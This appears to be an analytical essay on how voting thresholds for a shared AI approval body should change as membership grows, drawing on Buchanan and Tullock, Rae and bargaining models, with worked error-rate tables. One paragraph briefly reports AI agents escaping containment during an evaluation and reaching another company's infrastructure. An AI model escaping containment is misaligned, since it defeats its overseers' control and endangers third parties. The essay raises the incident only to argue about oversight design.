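# Voting thresholds for a shared AI approval body as its membership grows

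## What a shared approval body votes on and how a vote can go wrong

A shared approval body is a group whose members need its approval, by vote, before they take specified steps. In artificial intelligence (AI), the step might be a very large training run, the release of a new model, or its first use inside the company that built it. The members might be AI developers, states or national regulators. Diplomacy already has similar arrangements. For example, a World Trade Organization member needs a three-quarters vote to get a waiver from one of its obligations, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The compiler of this informal review calls it rough and took much of its information from conversations with language models.

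The body's charter has to state how many members must vote yes to approve something. A number that works for three members can work badly for nine and worse for thirty, even if the charter stays the same and every member judges as carefully as before.

As of late November 2026, no body appears to have binding power to approve or refuse the most advanced ("frontier") AI models on behalf of several states. The binding duties mentioned in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* come from California law and the EU's AI Act. In September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability levels, but they did not ask for a vote on whether a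 model may go ahead. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments and nine companies left oversight with national authorities. Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China's foreign ministry describes the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 38 founding members, as a forum for practical cooperation and capacity building.

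### The step and the members

The incidents an approval body can prevent depend on which step its members vote on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update points out that this and the year's other prominent incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A body that voted only on releases would not have held a vote before these incidents happened.

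If members vote before a training run, they must judge a system that does not exist yet from forecasts and the behaviour of its predecessors, so they will probably make more mistakes than they would with a finished model. For a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the last useful vote is the one before publication, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

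What a yes or no vote means also depends on who the members are. Developers would be voting on their competitors' models. States have industries to promote and rivals to watch, and regulators may answer to governments that disagree. The eighteen signatories in Paris show that companies and governments will sign the same text, but accepting another signatory's refusal to approve a model is much harder than signing.

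### Counting to a threshold

If a body has *n* members and an approval needs *k* yes votes, the threshold is *k* of *n*. Under unanimity, *k* equals *n*. Under a simple majority, *k* is the smallest whole number above half of *n*, such as two of three or five of nine. A supermajority falls between a simple majority and unanimity, such as six of nine, which is two thirds.

The number of yes votes needed for approval also determines how many members can block it. If a body has *n* members and approval needs *k* yes votes, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it by withholding theirs. Blocking takes five members under a five-of-nine rule and three under a seven-of-nine rule. Under a nine-of-nine rule, every member has a veto, the power to block an approval however the others vote. Some bodies give only a few members a veto. The UN Security Council, for instance, requires nine votes out of fifteen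 and gives each permanent member a veto.

Consensus differs from unanimity in that a proposal passes if no member objects, so silence counts as consent. A member that is absent, undecided or still reading the file therefore lets through a proposal that it would hold up under unanimity.

A threshold also needs a denominator, the total against which the yes votes are measured. On 25 November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The 79 were 58% of the votes for or against, enough for a simple majority. Two thirds of those votes would have been 91, and a majority of all 183 delegations that voted or abstained would have been 92. The draft could not have passed by consensus, because the United States and the European Union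 objected. The same ballots can therefore pass or fail a resolution, depending on which rule the delegates adopted beforehand. In a *k*-of-*n* approval body the denominator is the whole membership, so an abstention has the same effect as a no.

According to Forethought's review, about 45% of international organisations after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% required unanimity and 20% used weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more than others'. The review also cites the political scientists Blake and Payton, who found that smaller organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to choose unanimity. A new AI approval body would probably be small and concerned with security.

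### Two errors and a delay

The body can approve a step that turns out harmful (a wrongful approval) or refuse one that would have been safe and useful (a wrongful refusal). It may also fail to decide. By default, the step then does not go ahead unless the rules provide otherwise, so delay has the same effect as a refusal for as long as it lasts.

Wrongful approvals are easier to see than wrongful refusals. A wrongful approval comes to light when something breaks, but a wrongly refused system never runs, so nobody can show afterwards that it would have been harmless. Even a refusal that the authorities later reverse can be hard to classify. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way round their safeguards. The company could not check nationality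 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The government issued the order without a vote, and Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order. The suspension was a sensible precaution with an unfortunately wide reach if the danger was real, and a wrongful refusal if it was not.

### Three members, then nine

A small calculation shows how changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose every system is either safe or harmful, and each member studies it and votes independently. A member approves a safe system with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.3. These figures are invented, and describe members who are fairly good but far from perfect judges.

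With three members under unanimity, a safe system passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Under majority rule it also passes when exactly two approve, which can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. That adds 0.243 and brings the total to 0.972. In general, if each member says yes with probability *p*, the chance of approval is

$$P(\text{approval})=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

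where the sum runs over every number of yes votes *j* that meets the threshold. The table applies this formula to both kinds of system, with a single judge in the first row for comparison.

| Yes votes required | Rule | Safe systems approved | Safe systems refused (wrongful refusal) | Harmful systems approved (wrongful approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | Single judge | 90.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
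| 2 of 3 | Majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 of 3 | Unanimity | 72.9% | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 of 9 | Majority | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | Supermajority | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | Supermajority | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | Unanimity | 38.7% | 61.3% | 0.002% |

If a body keeps unanimity as it grows from three members to nine, the share of safe systems it approves falls from almost 75% to less than 40%. Each new member multiplies the chance that a safe system passes by 0.9 and the chance that a harmful one passes by 0.3. The fourth member cuts wrongful approvals from 2.7% to 0.8%, which may well be worth the extra refusals. The ninth cuts them from about 0.007% to 0.002%, a gain hardly anyone would notice, and reduces approvals of safe systems by another 4 percentage points. Unanimity would let through 15% of safe systems with eighteen members, as many as signed in Paris,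 and fewer than 2% with 38, the founding membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

A charter that requires every member to agree is therefore moderately cautious with three members and close to a ban with 38. Founders who chose it for its caution may not have wanted a near-ban.

A nine-member body that requires seven votes makes fewer errors of both kinds than a three-member body that requires unanimity. It wrongly refuses 5.3% of safe systems, compared with 27.1% for the smaller body, and wrongly approves 0.4% of harmful ones, compared with 2.7%. Requiring six or eight votes of nine also beats unanimity among three on both errors (eight of nine approves 77.5% of safe systems and 0.04% of harmful ones), so the result does not depend on choosing exactly seven. Requiring only five votes does worse than unanimity among three on harmful systems, approving almost a tenth of them.

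This is because more votes carry more information. Among three members, a safe system gets 2.7 yes votes on average and a harmful one 0.9, a gap small enough for chance to erase easily. Among nine, the averages are 8.1 and 2.7. The scatter around the averages also grows, but more slowly than the gap, so a threshold can be set that most safe systems clear and very few harmful ones reach. Unanimity requires all nine votes, more than the average safe system gets. The best threshold depends on how often proposals are harmful and how serious each kind of error is, and there is a formula for calculating it.

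Consensus is not in the table because its result depends on how many members study the system. If all nine study it and object whenever they would have voted no, consensus gives the same figures as unanimity. If only two study it and the other seven stay silent, 81% of safe systems and 9% of harmful ones pass, even though every member still formally has a veto.

### When the default runs the other way

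A high threshold protects against harm only if the proposed step cannot go ahead without approval. Licensing works this way. For example, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a national regulator with a three-tiered licensing system for models above certain levels of computing power. Only developers that meet the safety requirements would be allowed to proceed.

Other proposals would allow intervention in work already under way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI's leaders want an organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when necessary. If development continues by default until the members vote to slow it, a high voting threshold now protects the developer.

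Each of the same nine members recognises a harmful system with probability 0.7 and would vote to stop it. If stopping a system takes all nine votes, they stop only 4% of harmful systems. If it takes seven, they stop 46% and let through 54%, compared with the 0.4% they let through when seven votes are needed to approve a system. The default makes no difference only when an odd-numbered body decides by simple majority and everyone votes, since five of the nine votes then settle the matter either way.

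Suppose the members of an approval body approve a model and later learn that it is dangerous. Withdrawing the approval requires a new proposal, and the default is now that the model keeps running unless that proposal passes. A charter that requires unanimity for "all decisions" therefore makes approvals hard to obtain and very hard to withdraw. A drafter who wants caution at both stages needs a high threshold for approving a model and a low one for withdrawing the approval.

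### What the example takes for granted

The calculation treats the members' mistakes as independent. In practice they may make correlated errors, mistakes they share because they rely on the same information. In the extreme case, all nine vote the same way based on one test report. They then approve 90% of safe systems and 30% of harmful ones under every threshold from one to nine, like the single judge in the first row. The signatories in Paris committed to a common evaluation framework, with shared technical standards and tools. This should make results easier to compare, but it may also make members more likely to share mistakes.

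The members also share the aim of approving safe systems and keeping harmful ones out, but a rival developer might vote no simply to hold up a competitor. Unanimity gives the most protection against a careless majority, but if one of the nine members refuses everything, it approves nothing. A seven-of-nine rule would still approve 81% of safe systems.

Finally, the analysis assumes a single ballot, with no bargaining beforehand and no second attempt afterward. In practice, a refused developer will normally try again. If a developer submitted a harmful system ten times to a three-member body that requires unanimity, and the members judged it afresh each time, the system would have a 24% chance of being approved at least once. If approval required seven of nine votes, the chance would be 4%. Safe systems would also benefit from second chances, but they would have to wait through another round.

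## Buchanan and Tullock's two costs of a voting rule

The nine members in the earlier calculation all wanted safe systems approved and harmful ones refused, and they voted once, without bargaining. Members of a real body have interests of their own and bargain over them. *The Calculus of Consent*, by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), gives the standard account of how a group should set its threshold under those conditions. It considers one person who must choose a voting rule before anyone knows which proposals will come up, or who will gain and lose from them. That person expects two kinds of cost.

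External cost is the loss a member expects from decisions that others pass against its interest. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group. It falls as the threshold rises, because a proposal that hurts one member then needs more support from the others. At unanimity it is zero, because each member would veto any proposal that hurt it.

Decision cost is the time, bargaining and effort needed to get enough members to agree to meet the threshold. Buchanan and Tullock don't count the effort each member spends making up its own mind. Decision cost rises with the threshold, and they expect it to rise very steeply near unanimity.

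In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the central chapter of the book, they draw both costs on one diagram. The horizontal axis gives the number of members who must agree and the vertical axis the expected cost to one member. One curve slopes down to zero at full membership and the other slopes up. Adding them vertically gives a third curve, usually shaped like a U, and the best threshold lies under its lowest point. If *E*(*k*) is the external cost and *D*(*k*) the decision cost when approval needs *k* of *n* votes, the problem is

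$$\min_{1\le k\le n}\;\bigl[E(k)+D(k)\bigr]$$

A group should therefore keep raising the threshold as long as requiring one more vote reduces external costs by more than it increases decision costs.

### Why the last votes cost the most

When two parties can both gain from a deal, they still have to divide the gain. Each does better by hiding how much it wants the deal, and the effort spent on this produces nothing for the group. With three parties, the deal still needs everyone's consent, but each party now bears only part of the blame if the talks fail, so Buchanan and Tullock expect each to concede less readily.

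Under unanimity, every member has a monopoly on something the others need, its own consent. Each can try to take the whole benefit of the agreement in exchange for that consent, and the most stubborn member gets the most. In an approval body, a member might withhold its vote on a harmless model until the developer offered it early access or its government won a trade concession.

Lowering the threshold slightly below unanimity greatly reduces a single voter's power to hold out, because the others can turn to someone else. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where any 20% of the neighbouring property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. An owner who could have held out for the whole gain under unanimity will hesitate to refuse compensation under this rule, because a refusal is worthless unless enough neighbours refuse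 too.

For the same reason, getting five votes out of nine is much easier than getting five out of five. Both need five members to agree, but in the larger group four others can replace anyone who asks too much.

### A worked case with nine members

Buchanan and Tullock draw their curves without numbers, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose each vote by which the threshold falls short of unanimity costs a member 1 unit in expected external cost, which makes *E*(*k*) = 9 − *k*. Let the decision cost be the number of votes required divided by the number of members it takes to block:

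$$D(k)=\frac{k}{n-k+1}$$

Under a five-of-nine rule, blocking takes five members, so the decision cost is 5/5 = 1. Under unanimity, one member can block, so the cost is 9/1 = 9.

| Yes votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 of 9 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 of 9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 of 9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 of 9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
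| 8 of 9 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The best threshold is seven of nine. Going from six votes to seven reduces external cost by 1 unit and adds 0.8 units of decision cost. The eighth vote adds 1.7 units of decision cost, and the ninth adds 5. A founder who chose six or eight would lose little, but the total cost of unanimity is more than twice that of the best rule.

The best threshold rises with the cost of each vote short of unanimity. If that cost is 2 units, the best threshold is eight of nine. Above 5 units, unanimity is best, despite the bargaining it requires.

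The members could also skip voting and let each developer decide for itself. Suppose the models that others release without asking would then cost each member 6 units. Any threshold from four to eight would be better than having no body, but unanimity, at 9 units, would be worse. Buchanan and Tullock make the same point with their diagram. Below some threshold, members fear the group's decisions more than each other's private ones, and above a higher threshold, bargaining uses up everything they could gain.

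### Larger and more varied groups

Buchanan and Tullock compare a country of 100 voters with one of 1,000. A simple majority takes 51 votes in the first and 501 in the second, so agreement is harder to reach in the larger country. A bad decision may harm each citizen about as much in either country. They conclude that the smaller country should normally require a larger share of its voters to agree.

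The illustration gives the same result when the external cost stays at 9 units multiplied by the share of members whose votes are not required, and only the number of members changes. The best threshold is three of three members (100%), seven of nine (78%), 13 of 18 (72%) and 26 of 38 (68%). The cost of unanimity rises from 3 units to 38. The decision-cost formula includes only the power to hold out. If each additional vote also took a fixed amount of work to collect, the best share would fall further as the group grew.

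Adding members can still be worthwhile. Buchanan and Tullock would admit outsiders as long as the spillover harm from excluding them exceeds the decision cost they add. Their framework therefore supports admitting a state with a major AI developer before one with none, if both would bargain equally hard.

Differences among members raise both costs. People who know each other's interests poorly bargain more stubbornly, and they also have more to fear from being outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that strict rules are hardest to use in the divided groups that most need them. If both costs double in the nine-member illustration, the best threshold is still seven, but the sum rises from 4.3 to 8.7. If leaving each developer to decide for itself still costs 6, the members are now better off without the body. Buchanan and Tullock therefore recommend that divided communities decide fewer things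 collectively. They suggest that Sweden could sensibly put more activities under collective control than India, Switzerland or the United States.

Buchanan and Tullock also limit their argument to groups whose members cannot predict which side they will be on. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others has reason to choose a rule that works well on average. They say their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one already has the advantage. This is a serious limit for an AI approval body, because a company that plans to submit a frontier model every few months and a state with no frontier developer can already guess how they will usually vote. Each can be expected to argue for the threshold that suits it.

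### Different decisions, different thresholds

The two curves differ by kind of decision, so a single threshold for everything would be a mistake. Buchanan and Tullock separate decisions that alter people's established rights, such as property rights, from the ordinary business of government. A member can lose so much from the first kind that it will accept a lot of bargaining to get something close to a veto. The possible loss is smaller for ordinary business, such as fire precautions or mosquito control, so a lower threshold is enough.

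Simple majority has no special standing in this scheme. The two curves give no clear reason to prefer 51% to 49%, and Buchanan and Tullock put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that either curve bends sharply at the midpoint.

Other rules can partly replace a high threshold. If laws must apply to everyone alike, or those who benefit from a service must pay for it, a majority has less opportunity to profit at a minority's expense. This lowers the external cost, so members can accept a lower threshold. An approval body could similarly apply the same tests to every developer, so that a majority could not write special conditions for a rival.

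### The case for simple majority

The political scientist Douglas Rae reached a more definite answer in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969) by asking how often a member gets its way. A member is disappointed when the committee rejects a proposal the member supports or passes one the member opposes. Rae assumed that each member is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, decides independently of the others, and minds both kinds of disappointment equally. He found that simple majority then makes disappointment least likely, and Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

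Raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 votes changes the result only when exactly *k* of the *n* members vote yes. The proposal then fails instead of passing, which disappoints its *k* supporters instead of its *n* − *k* opponents. The increase therefore reduces disappointment only while *k* is less than half of *n*. With nine members, moving from four to five spares five opponents and disappoints four supporters, while moving from five to six spares four opponents and disappoints five supporters. In a body with an even number of members, a threshold of exactly half does as well as a simple majority, because a tied vote disappoints the same number either way.

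For nine members, the chance that a given member is disappointed by a vote is 36% under a five-of-nine rule, 45% under seven of nine and 50% under unanimity. It is also 50% if any single member can pass a proposal. Under unanimity, no proposal passes against a member's wishes, so all the disappointment comes from blocked proposals that members wanted.

The vote-by-vote argument does not need even odds of a yes, provided every member expects to be on the losing side equally often. It depends much more on the assumption that unwanted approval and unwanted refusal are equally bad. Rae notes that a conservative would probably mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. If unwanted approval is *w* times as bad as unwanted refusal, raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 is an improvement as long as *w*(*n* − *k*) is greater than *k*. The best threshold is therefore near *w*/(1 + *w*)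 of the membership, which is two thirds if unwanted approval is twice as bad and three quarters if it is three times as bad.

On this reckoning, a member of a body of *n* members prefers unanimity only if they mind an unwanted approval more than *n* − 1 times as much as an unwanted refusal. The ratio must exceed two in a body of three, eight in a body of nine and 37 in a body of 38. Some AI decisions may reach such ratios, and the later discussion of costs covers what is known about them. A founder who supports unanimity at three members and still supports it at 38 has in effect become much more averse to unwanted approvals, perhaps without noticing.

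Rae's members also have a reason to stop voting independently. Under majority rule in a committee of five, each member gets its way in 11 votes out of 16. If three of them settle their position by majority among themselves and then vote together, each of the three gets its way in 12 out of 16. The other two get their way less often, so members no longer share the losses equally.

### What a blocked proposal costs

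Buchanan and Tullock would arrive at unanimity if they ignored decision costs. Rae does ignore them, but arrives at simple majority because he counts a blocked proposal as a loss to everyone who wanted it. Buchanan and Tullock's diagram leaves out this loss, so external cost is zero at unanimity however many good proposals fail.

Buchanan and Tullock defend this in *The Rule of Unanimity* by pointing to compensation. Their example is a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. If the damage exceeds the cost of cleaner equipment, the residents can pay for the equipment and still be better off, and the factory owner has no reason to refuse. When bargaining is free, unanimity blocks only proposals whose gains are too small to compensate the losers. In practice good proposals do fail, but Buchanan and Tullock count the value of those lost deals as part of the decision cost. They infer that the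 cost of bargaining is the only good reason to accept less than unanimity.

The argument is consistent, but it depends on an assumption about who must pay whom. In the example, the factory may smoke until somebody pays it to stop. If it needed the residents' permission first, the owner would have to pay them. The default determines which side starts with the advantage, and unanimity protects that side. In an approval body, development is blocked by default, so under unanimity the developer must win over every member. If development continues by default, those who fear the model must win over its developer. A developer with a veto then bears no external cost from the vote, while everyone else remains exposed to such costs.

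Rae (1975) later took the objection further. He traced the ideal of government by consent from John Locke to Buchanan and Tullock, and argued that nobody can escape being vulnerable to the authority of others and that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. In an approval vote, for example, either the model's opponents live with a risk they did not accept or its supporters live with a refusal they did not accept.

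Early reviewers of *The Calculus of Consent* also complained that its emphasis on unanimity favoured the status quo. In his foreword to the 1999 edition, the economist Robert Tollison calls this shortsighted, because the book inspired many studies of alternatives to simple majority voting. He describes the book's influence fairly but does not answer the objection, since unanimity still favours whatever the default is.

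### Putting numbers on the curves

Rae doubted that anyone could add the two costs on a single scale. Kim and Park (2020), in *A model and the behavioral implications of the calculus of consent*, attempt it by measuring both in votes. When a proposal passes, the external cost is the number of members who opposed it. When it fails, the decision cost is the number of further votes it needed. If Pr(*s*) is the probability of exactly *s* yes votes among *N* members, the expected costs per member are

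$$E(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=k}^{N-1}\Pr(s)(N-s),\qquad D(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{k-1}\Pr(s)(k-s)$$

With 100 members, each equally likely to vote yes or no, the sum of the two costs is lowest at a threshold of 58 votes. The same formulas give thresholds of six votes out of nine and 23 out of 38, so here too the best threshold, as a share of members, falls as the group grows.

Kim and Park then vary the assumptions. If some members lose repeatedly across many issues, so that the external cost is ten times as high, the best threshold rises to 64. If members feel losses more keenly than gains, it rises to 62, although the parameter values for this case differ between the paper's text and a figure caption. If online communication polarises opinion and makes agreement harder, the threshold falls to 54.

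These results support the general shape of Buchanan and Tullock's diagram, but 58% would be a poor guide for a charter. Kim and Park criticise earlier models for depending heavily on one parameter, the cost of each round of decision-making. They avoid this by giving one overridden opponent the same cost as one missing vote, which is itself a strong assumption. Under a threshold of 58, only about 7% of proposals pass, and the model assigns little cost to the other 93% because most fall just a few votes short. The model also includes almost no hold-out bargaining. Its term for strategic behaviour raises decision cost by at most 10% as the threshold approaches unanimity, where Buchanan and Tullock expect that cost to rise steeply. Models that represent delay round by round handle this better.

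### When the lowest point is at an end

The U-shaped sum is an assumption. Nguyen (2024) points out in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that it depends on how the two curves bend. On the usual diagram, each extra vote required reduces external cost by less than the one before and adds more decision cost. Either pattern can reverse. Where a decision threatens established rights, members may feel unsafe until the threshold is close to unanimity, so the last few votes reduce external cost the most. Buchanan and Tullock drew such a curve. Reluctant members may also become easier to persuade once most others have agreed, so the last votes add less decision cost.

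If both patterns reverse, the sum is highest somewhere in the middle and lowest at one of the ends. The group should then either require unanimity or make no collective decisions, depending on whether bargaining to unanimity costs less than the harm members do each other when they act alone. If acting alone and bargaining to unanimity each cost a member 9 units, the two options would be equally good, and every threshold between them would be worse.

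Several thresholds may also tie for the lowest total cost. If each extra vote required reduces external cost by one unit and raises decision cost by one unit, the total is the same at every threshold. Nguyen concludes that members then cannot choose by cost alone and need another standard or a further round of bargaining.

His claim that the usual curves always put the best threshold between the extremes is too strong. A sum that bends the usual way has only one lowest point, but that point can be at one of the extremes. If each vote short of unanimity costs 12 units in the nine-member illustration, the sum keeps falling until the threshold reaches nine of nine. His example of unanimous votes in Communist parties is also weak evidence for a unanimity rule, since members who fear punishment for dissent will vote together under any threshold.

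The shape of an approval body's decision-cost curve depends largely on why the last members hesitate. A regulator waiting to see what its more experienced counterparts decide becomes easier to persuade as the yes votes accumulate, while a competitor that knows its vote is the last one needed becomes harder to persuade. If a body has both kinds of member, its curve could flatten for a while and then climb steeply at the end, and its founders would be unlikely to know the shape before the first few votes.

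## How size and disagreement turn strict rules into delay

As the earlier calculation showed, each new member lowers the chance of unanimous approval, and the resulting delay adds to decision cost. Suppose each member independently finds a proposal acceptable with probability 0.9, whether or not it is safe. The members then approve unanimously in 59% of rounds if there are five of them, 35% if there are ten and 12% if there are 20. If the proposer revises each failed proposal and every member considers it afresh, the average number of rounds is one divided by the chance of passing. At three months a round, approval takes an average of about five months with five members, almost nine with ten and about 25 with 20.

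Those averages hold only if a revision can win over whoever objected. A government that opposes a whole class of models on principle will vote no again three months later. If no member ever changed its vote, 88% of proposals would never pass a 20-member body, however often the proposer brought them back.

When a rule requires a fixed fraction of the members to agree, growth can help or hurt. The table shows the effect under a two-thirds rule.

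| Members | Yes votes required | Chance of passing if each member accepts with probability 0.75 | Chance of passing if each member accepts with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 83% | 48% |
| 18 | 12 | 86% | 37% |
| 30 | 20 | 89% | 29% |
| 90 | 60 | 97% | 12% |

As a group grows, unexpected votes cancel out and the share of yes votes stays closer to its average. The chance of passing therefore moves towards one if average support is above the required fraction, and towards zero if it is below. Growth alone need not slow the body down, but adding members who are harder to please will. If a body grew from nine members to 30 and average acceptance stayed at 0.75, it would pass 89% of proposals instead of 83%. If the newcomers pulled the average down to 0.6, it would pass 29%.

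A proposal that appeals to one member also often appeals to others for the same reasons. Suppose each member accepts popular proposals with probability 0.98 and contentious ones with probability 0.82, and half of all proposals are of each kind. The average is still 0.9, but 20 members would now approve 34% of proposals unanimously instead of 12%. If a new proposal arrives every quarter, the average wait for an approval falls from 25 months to about nine. But nearly all the approvals go to popular proposals. A contentious one passes only 2% of the time, so if the body voted on the same one every quarter until it passed, the average wait would be about 13 years.

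Overlapping preferences also make a large body less likely to pass or refuse almost everything under a fixed fraction. Suppose the threshold is two thirds, and half of all proposals have 75% support while the other half have 60%. A very large body would pass the first half and refuse the second. If members instead voted independently, each with the average 67.5% chance of supporting any proposal, a large enough body would pass almost everything, because that average is just above two thirds.

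### Accepting now or waiting for something better

So far we have treated each member's chance of voting yes as fixed, but in practice it depends on what the member expects to get by waiting, which in turn depends on the threshold. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, model this as a collective search. A random proposal arrives each round, and the search ends when the body adopts the first one to get at least *k* yes votes. Members cannot amend a proposal or choose the next one, but each knows exactly what the current one would be worth to them. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any later gain by a discount factor δ, slightly below one. If the body never agrees, everyone gets zero.

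Member *i* accepts a proposal worth *u<sub>i</sub>* when

$$u_i\ge\delta v_i$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is what the member expects from continuing the search. If *P* is the chance that a round's proposal passes, the expected value of the whole search is

$$v=\frac{P}{1-\delta+\delta P}\;E[u\mid\text{the proposal passes}]$$

The fraction is the share of value left after the delay, and the second term is the average quality of the proposals that pass. If every proposal has the same total value and only the division among members varies, being selective can't raise quality, and Compte and Jehiel show that every reduction in the threshold makes members better off.

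In the more general case, each proposal has a common part *x*, which is the same for everyone, and a personal part θ<sub>i</sub>, which differs between members and averages zero:

$$u_i=x+\theta_i$$

For an approval body, *x* might be the general benefit of a new model after allowing for its risks. The personal part would cover how the model affects a member's industry or its rivals, and how cautious that member is. Heterogeneity is how much the personal part varies across members.

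In a large group, the share of members voting yes is very close to the probability that θ<sub>i</sub> exceeds δ*v* − *x*. Let α be the share of votes required, and let θ\*(α) be the level that a member's personal part exceeds with probability α. A proposal then passes when

$$x>\delta v-\theta^*(\alpha)$$

If members are ranked from least to most favourable by the personal part of their views, the decisive member under a two-thirds rule is the one a third of the way up. Under unanimity, it is the least favourable member.

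Compte and Jehiel then assume that members are very patient, with δ close to one. The best rule requires a share of votes equal to the probability that a member's personal part is positive, which is one half if positive and negative are equally likely. At that share or any higher one, each member's expected value is *x̄* + θ\*(α), where *x̄* is the highest possible common part. If this sum is zero or less, the body can disagree forever.

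In a later version of the paper, Jehiel and Compte (2017) describe the best threshold as the probability that a given member gets more than the average benefit. If proposals typically give 70% of members a little more than average and the other 30% much less, the best threshold is 70%. When a few members take most of the benefit, the best threshold falls below one half. An approval body might be in that position if the gains from a new model went mainly to the developer's home state, but its members would probably not accept a threshold that low.

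In Compte and Jehiel's example, the common part is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 3, and the personal part anywhere from −1 to 1. The second column of the table gives their result for very patient members. The other columns give solutions to the same large-group equations for members who lose 5% of the value each round.

| Share of votes required | Value per member, very patient members | Value per member, 5% lost each round | Average rounds to approval, 5% lost each round |
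|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.67 | 2.13 | 3.0 |
| One half | 3.00 | 2.18 | 4.3 |
| Two thirds | 2.67 | 2.13 | 6.2 |
| Three quarters | 2.50 | 2.07 | 7.4 |
| All | 2.00 | 1.78 | 13.0 |

Requiring one third of the votes produces the same value as requiring two thirds. With the lower threshold, members vote for mediocre proposals because they fear that others will soon pass something worse for them. With the higher threshold, better proposals pass, but they take twice as long.

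Under unanimity, even very patient members lose a whole unit, although they barely mind waiting. A proposal passes only if the member with a personal part of −1 also prefers approval to waiting, and the best possible proposal gives that member 3 − 1 = 2. If waiting were worth more than 2, that member would refuse every proposal, and waiting would then be worth nothing. Delay therefore has to lower the value of waiting to 2. More patience does not recover the loss, because members who mind each round less also hold out for more rounds.

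These formulas describe a large group. The problem is less severe in a small group, which may have no member near the bottom of the range. The least favourable personal part averages −0.5 among three members, −0.8 among nine and −0.95 among 38, so a body with 38 members has someone close to the worst case on almost every proposal.

Strict rules lose more value when members disagree more. Compte and Jehiel fix the range of the personal part at −1 to 1, but the example extends to a range from −*s* to *s*. The value for patient members is then 3 under a one-half rule, 3 − *s*/3 under two thirds and 3 − *s* under unanimity, so the loss under unanimity grows three times as fast as the loss under two thirds. If *s* doubles from 1 to 2, the value falls from 2 to 1 under unanimity and from 2.67 to 2.33 under two thirds. At *s* = 3, unanimity approves nothing, while two thirds still gives a value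 of 2.

The ranking of the voting rules depends on whether group size or patience grows first. Compte and Jehiel let the group grow first and then make its members more patient. If the group is fixed and its members become ever more patient, unanimity can be the best rule, as they acknowledge in discussing work by Albrecht and colleagues (2009), because the members can wait for a rare proposal that suits everyone. With three members, all the personal parts are positive in one proposal out of eight, but with nine members it is one in 512, which means an average wait of 128 years at three months a round. A small body with little to lose by waiting can reasonably keep unanimity, but the patience it needs roughly doubles with each new member.

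Two of the search model's assumptions fit an approval body poorly. The first is that every member knows what a proposal is worth to it, so no member can approve something that unexpectedly turns out harmful. The second is that the search ends with the first approval, whereas an approval body can approve one AI model and then another. The search model fits best when a refusal leads the developer to prepare a safer or more widely acceptable version, so that approving the current version means giving up the better one.

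### When members can pay each other

In the search model, a member that dislikes a proposal can only vote against it. Much of the bargaining literature assumes instead that members can divide the gains however they like, and unanimity looks far better under that assumption.

In each round of these models, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a surplus, and a set number of members must accept. In the standard version, by Baron and Ferejohn (1989), the surplus has a fixed size and the first proposal passes under every rule, so no threshold is better than another. Merlo and Wilson (1998) let the surplus vary from round to round and found that unanimity is efficient. Eraslan and Merlo (2002) found that lower thresholds typically do worse.

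Under unanimity, the proposer has to give every member at least what that member expects to get by waiting. Today's surplus is large enough for that only if it exceeds what the whole group expects to get by waiting, so the members agree exactly when agreeing now is better for the group. Under majority rule, the proposer can ignore the members whose votes it does not need. It can gain by dividing a small surplus now, and the members it includes accept because they may be left out next time.

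Compte and Jehiel work out this case for a large, patient group to compare it with their own model. If the surplus is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3, their equation gives an expected surplus of 3/(2 − α), where α is the share of votes needed. That is 2 at one half, 2.25 at two thirds and 3 at unanimity. The corresponding values in the search example were 3, 2.67 and 2, so allowing members to pay each other reverses the ranking of the thresholds.

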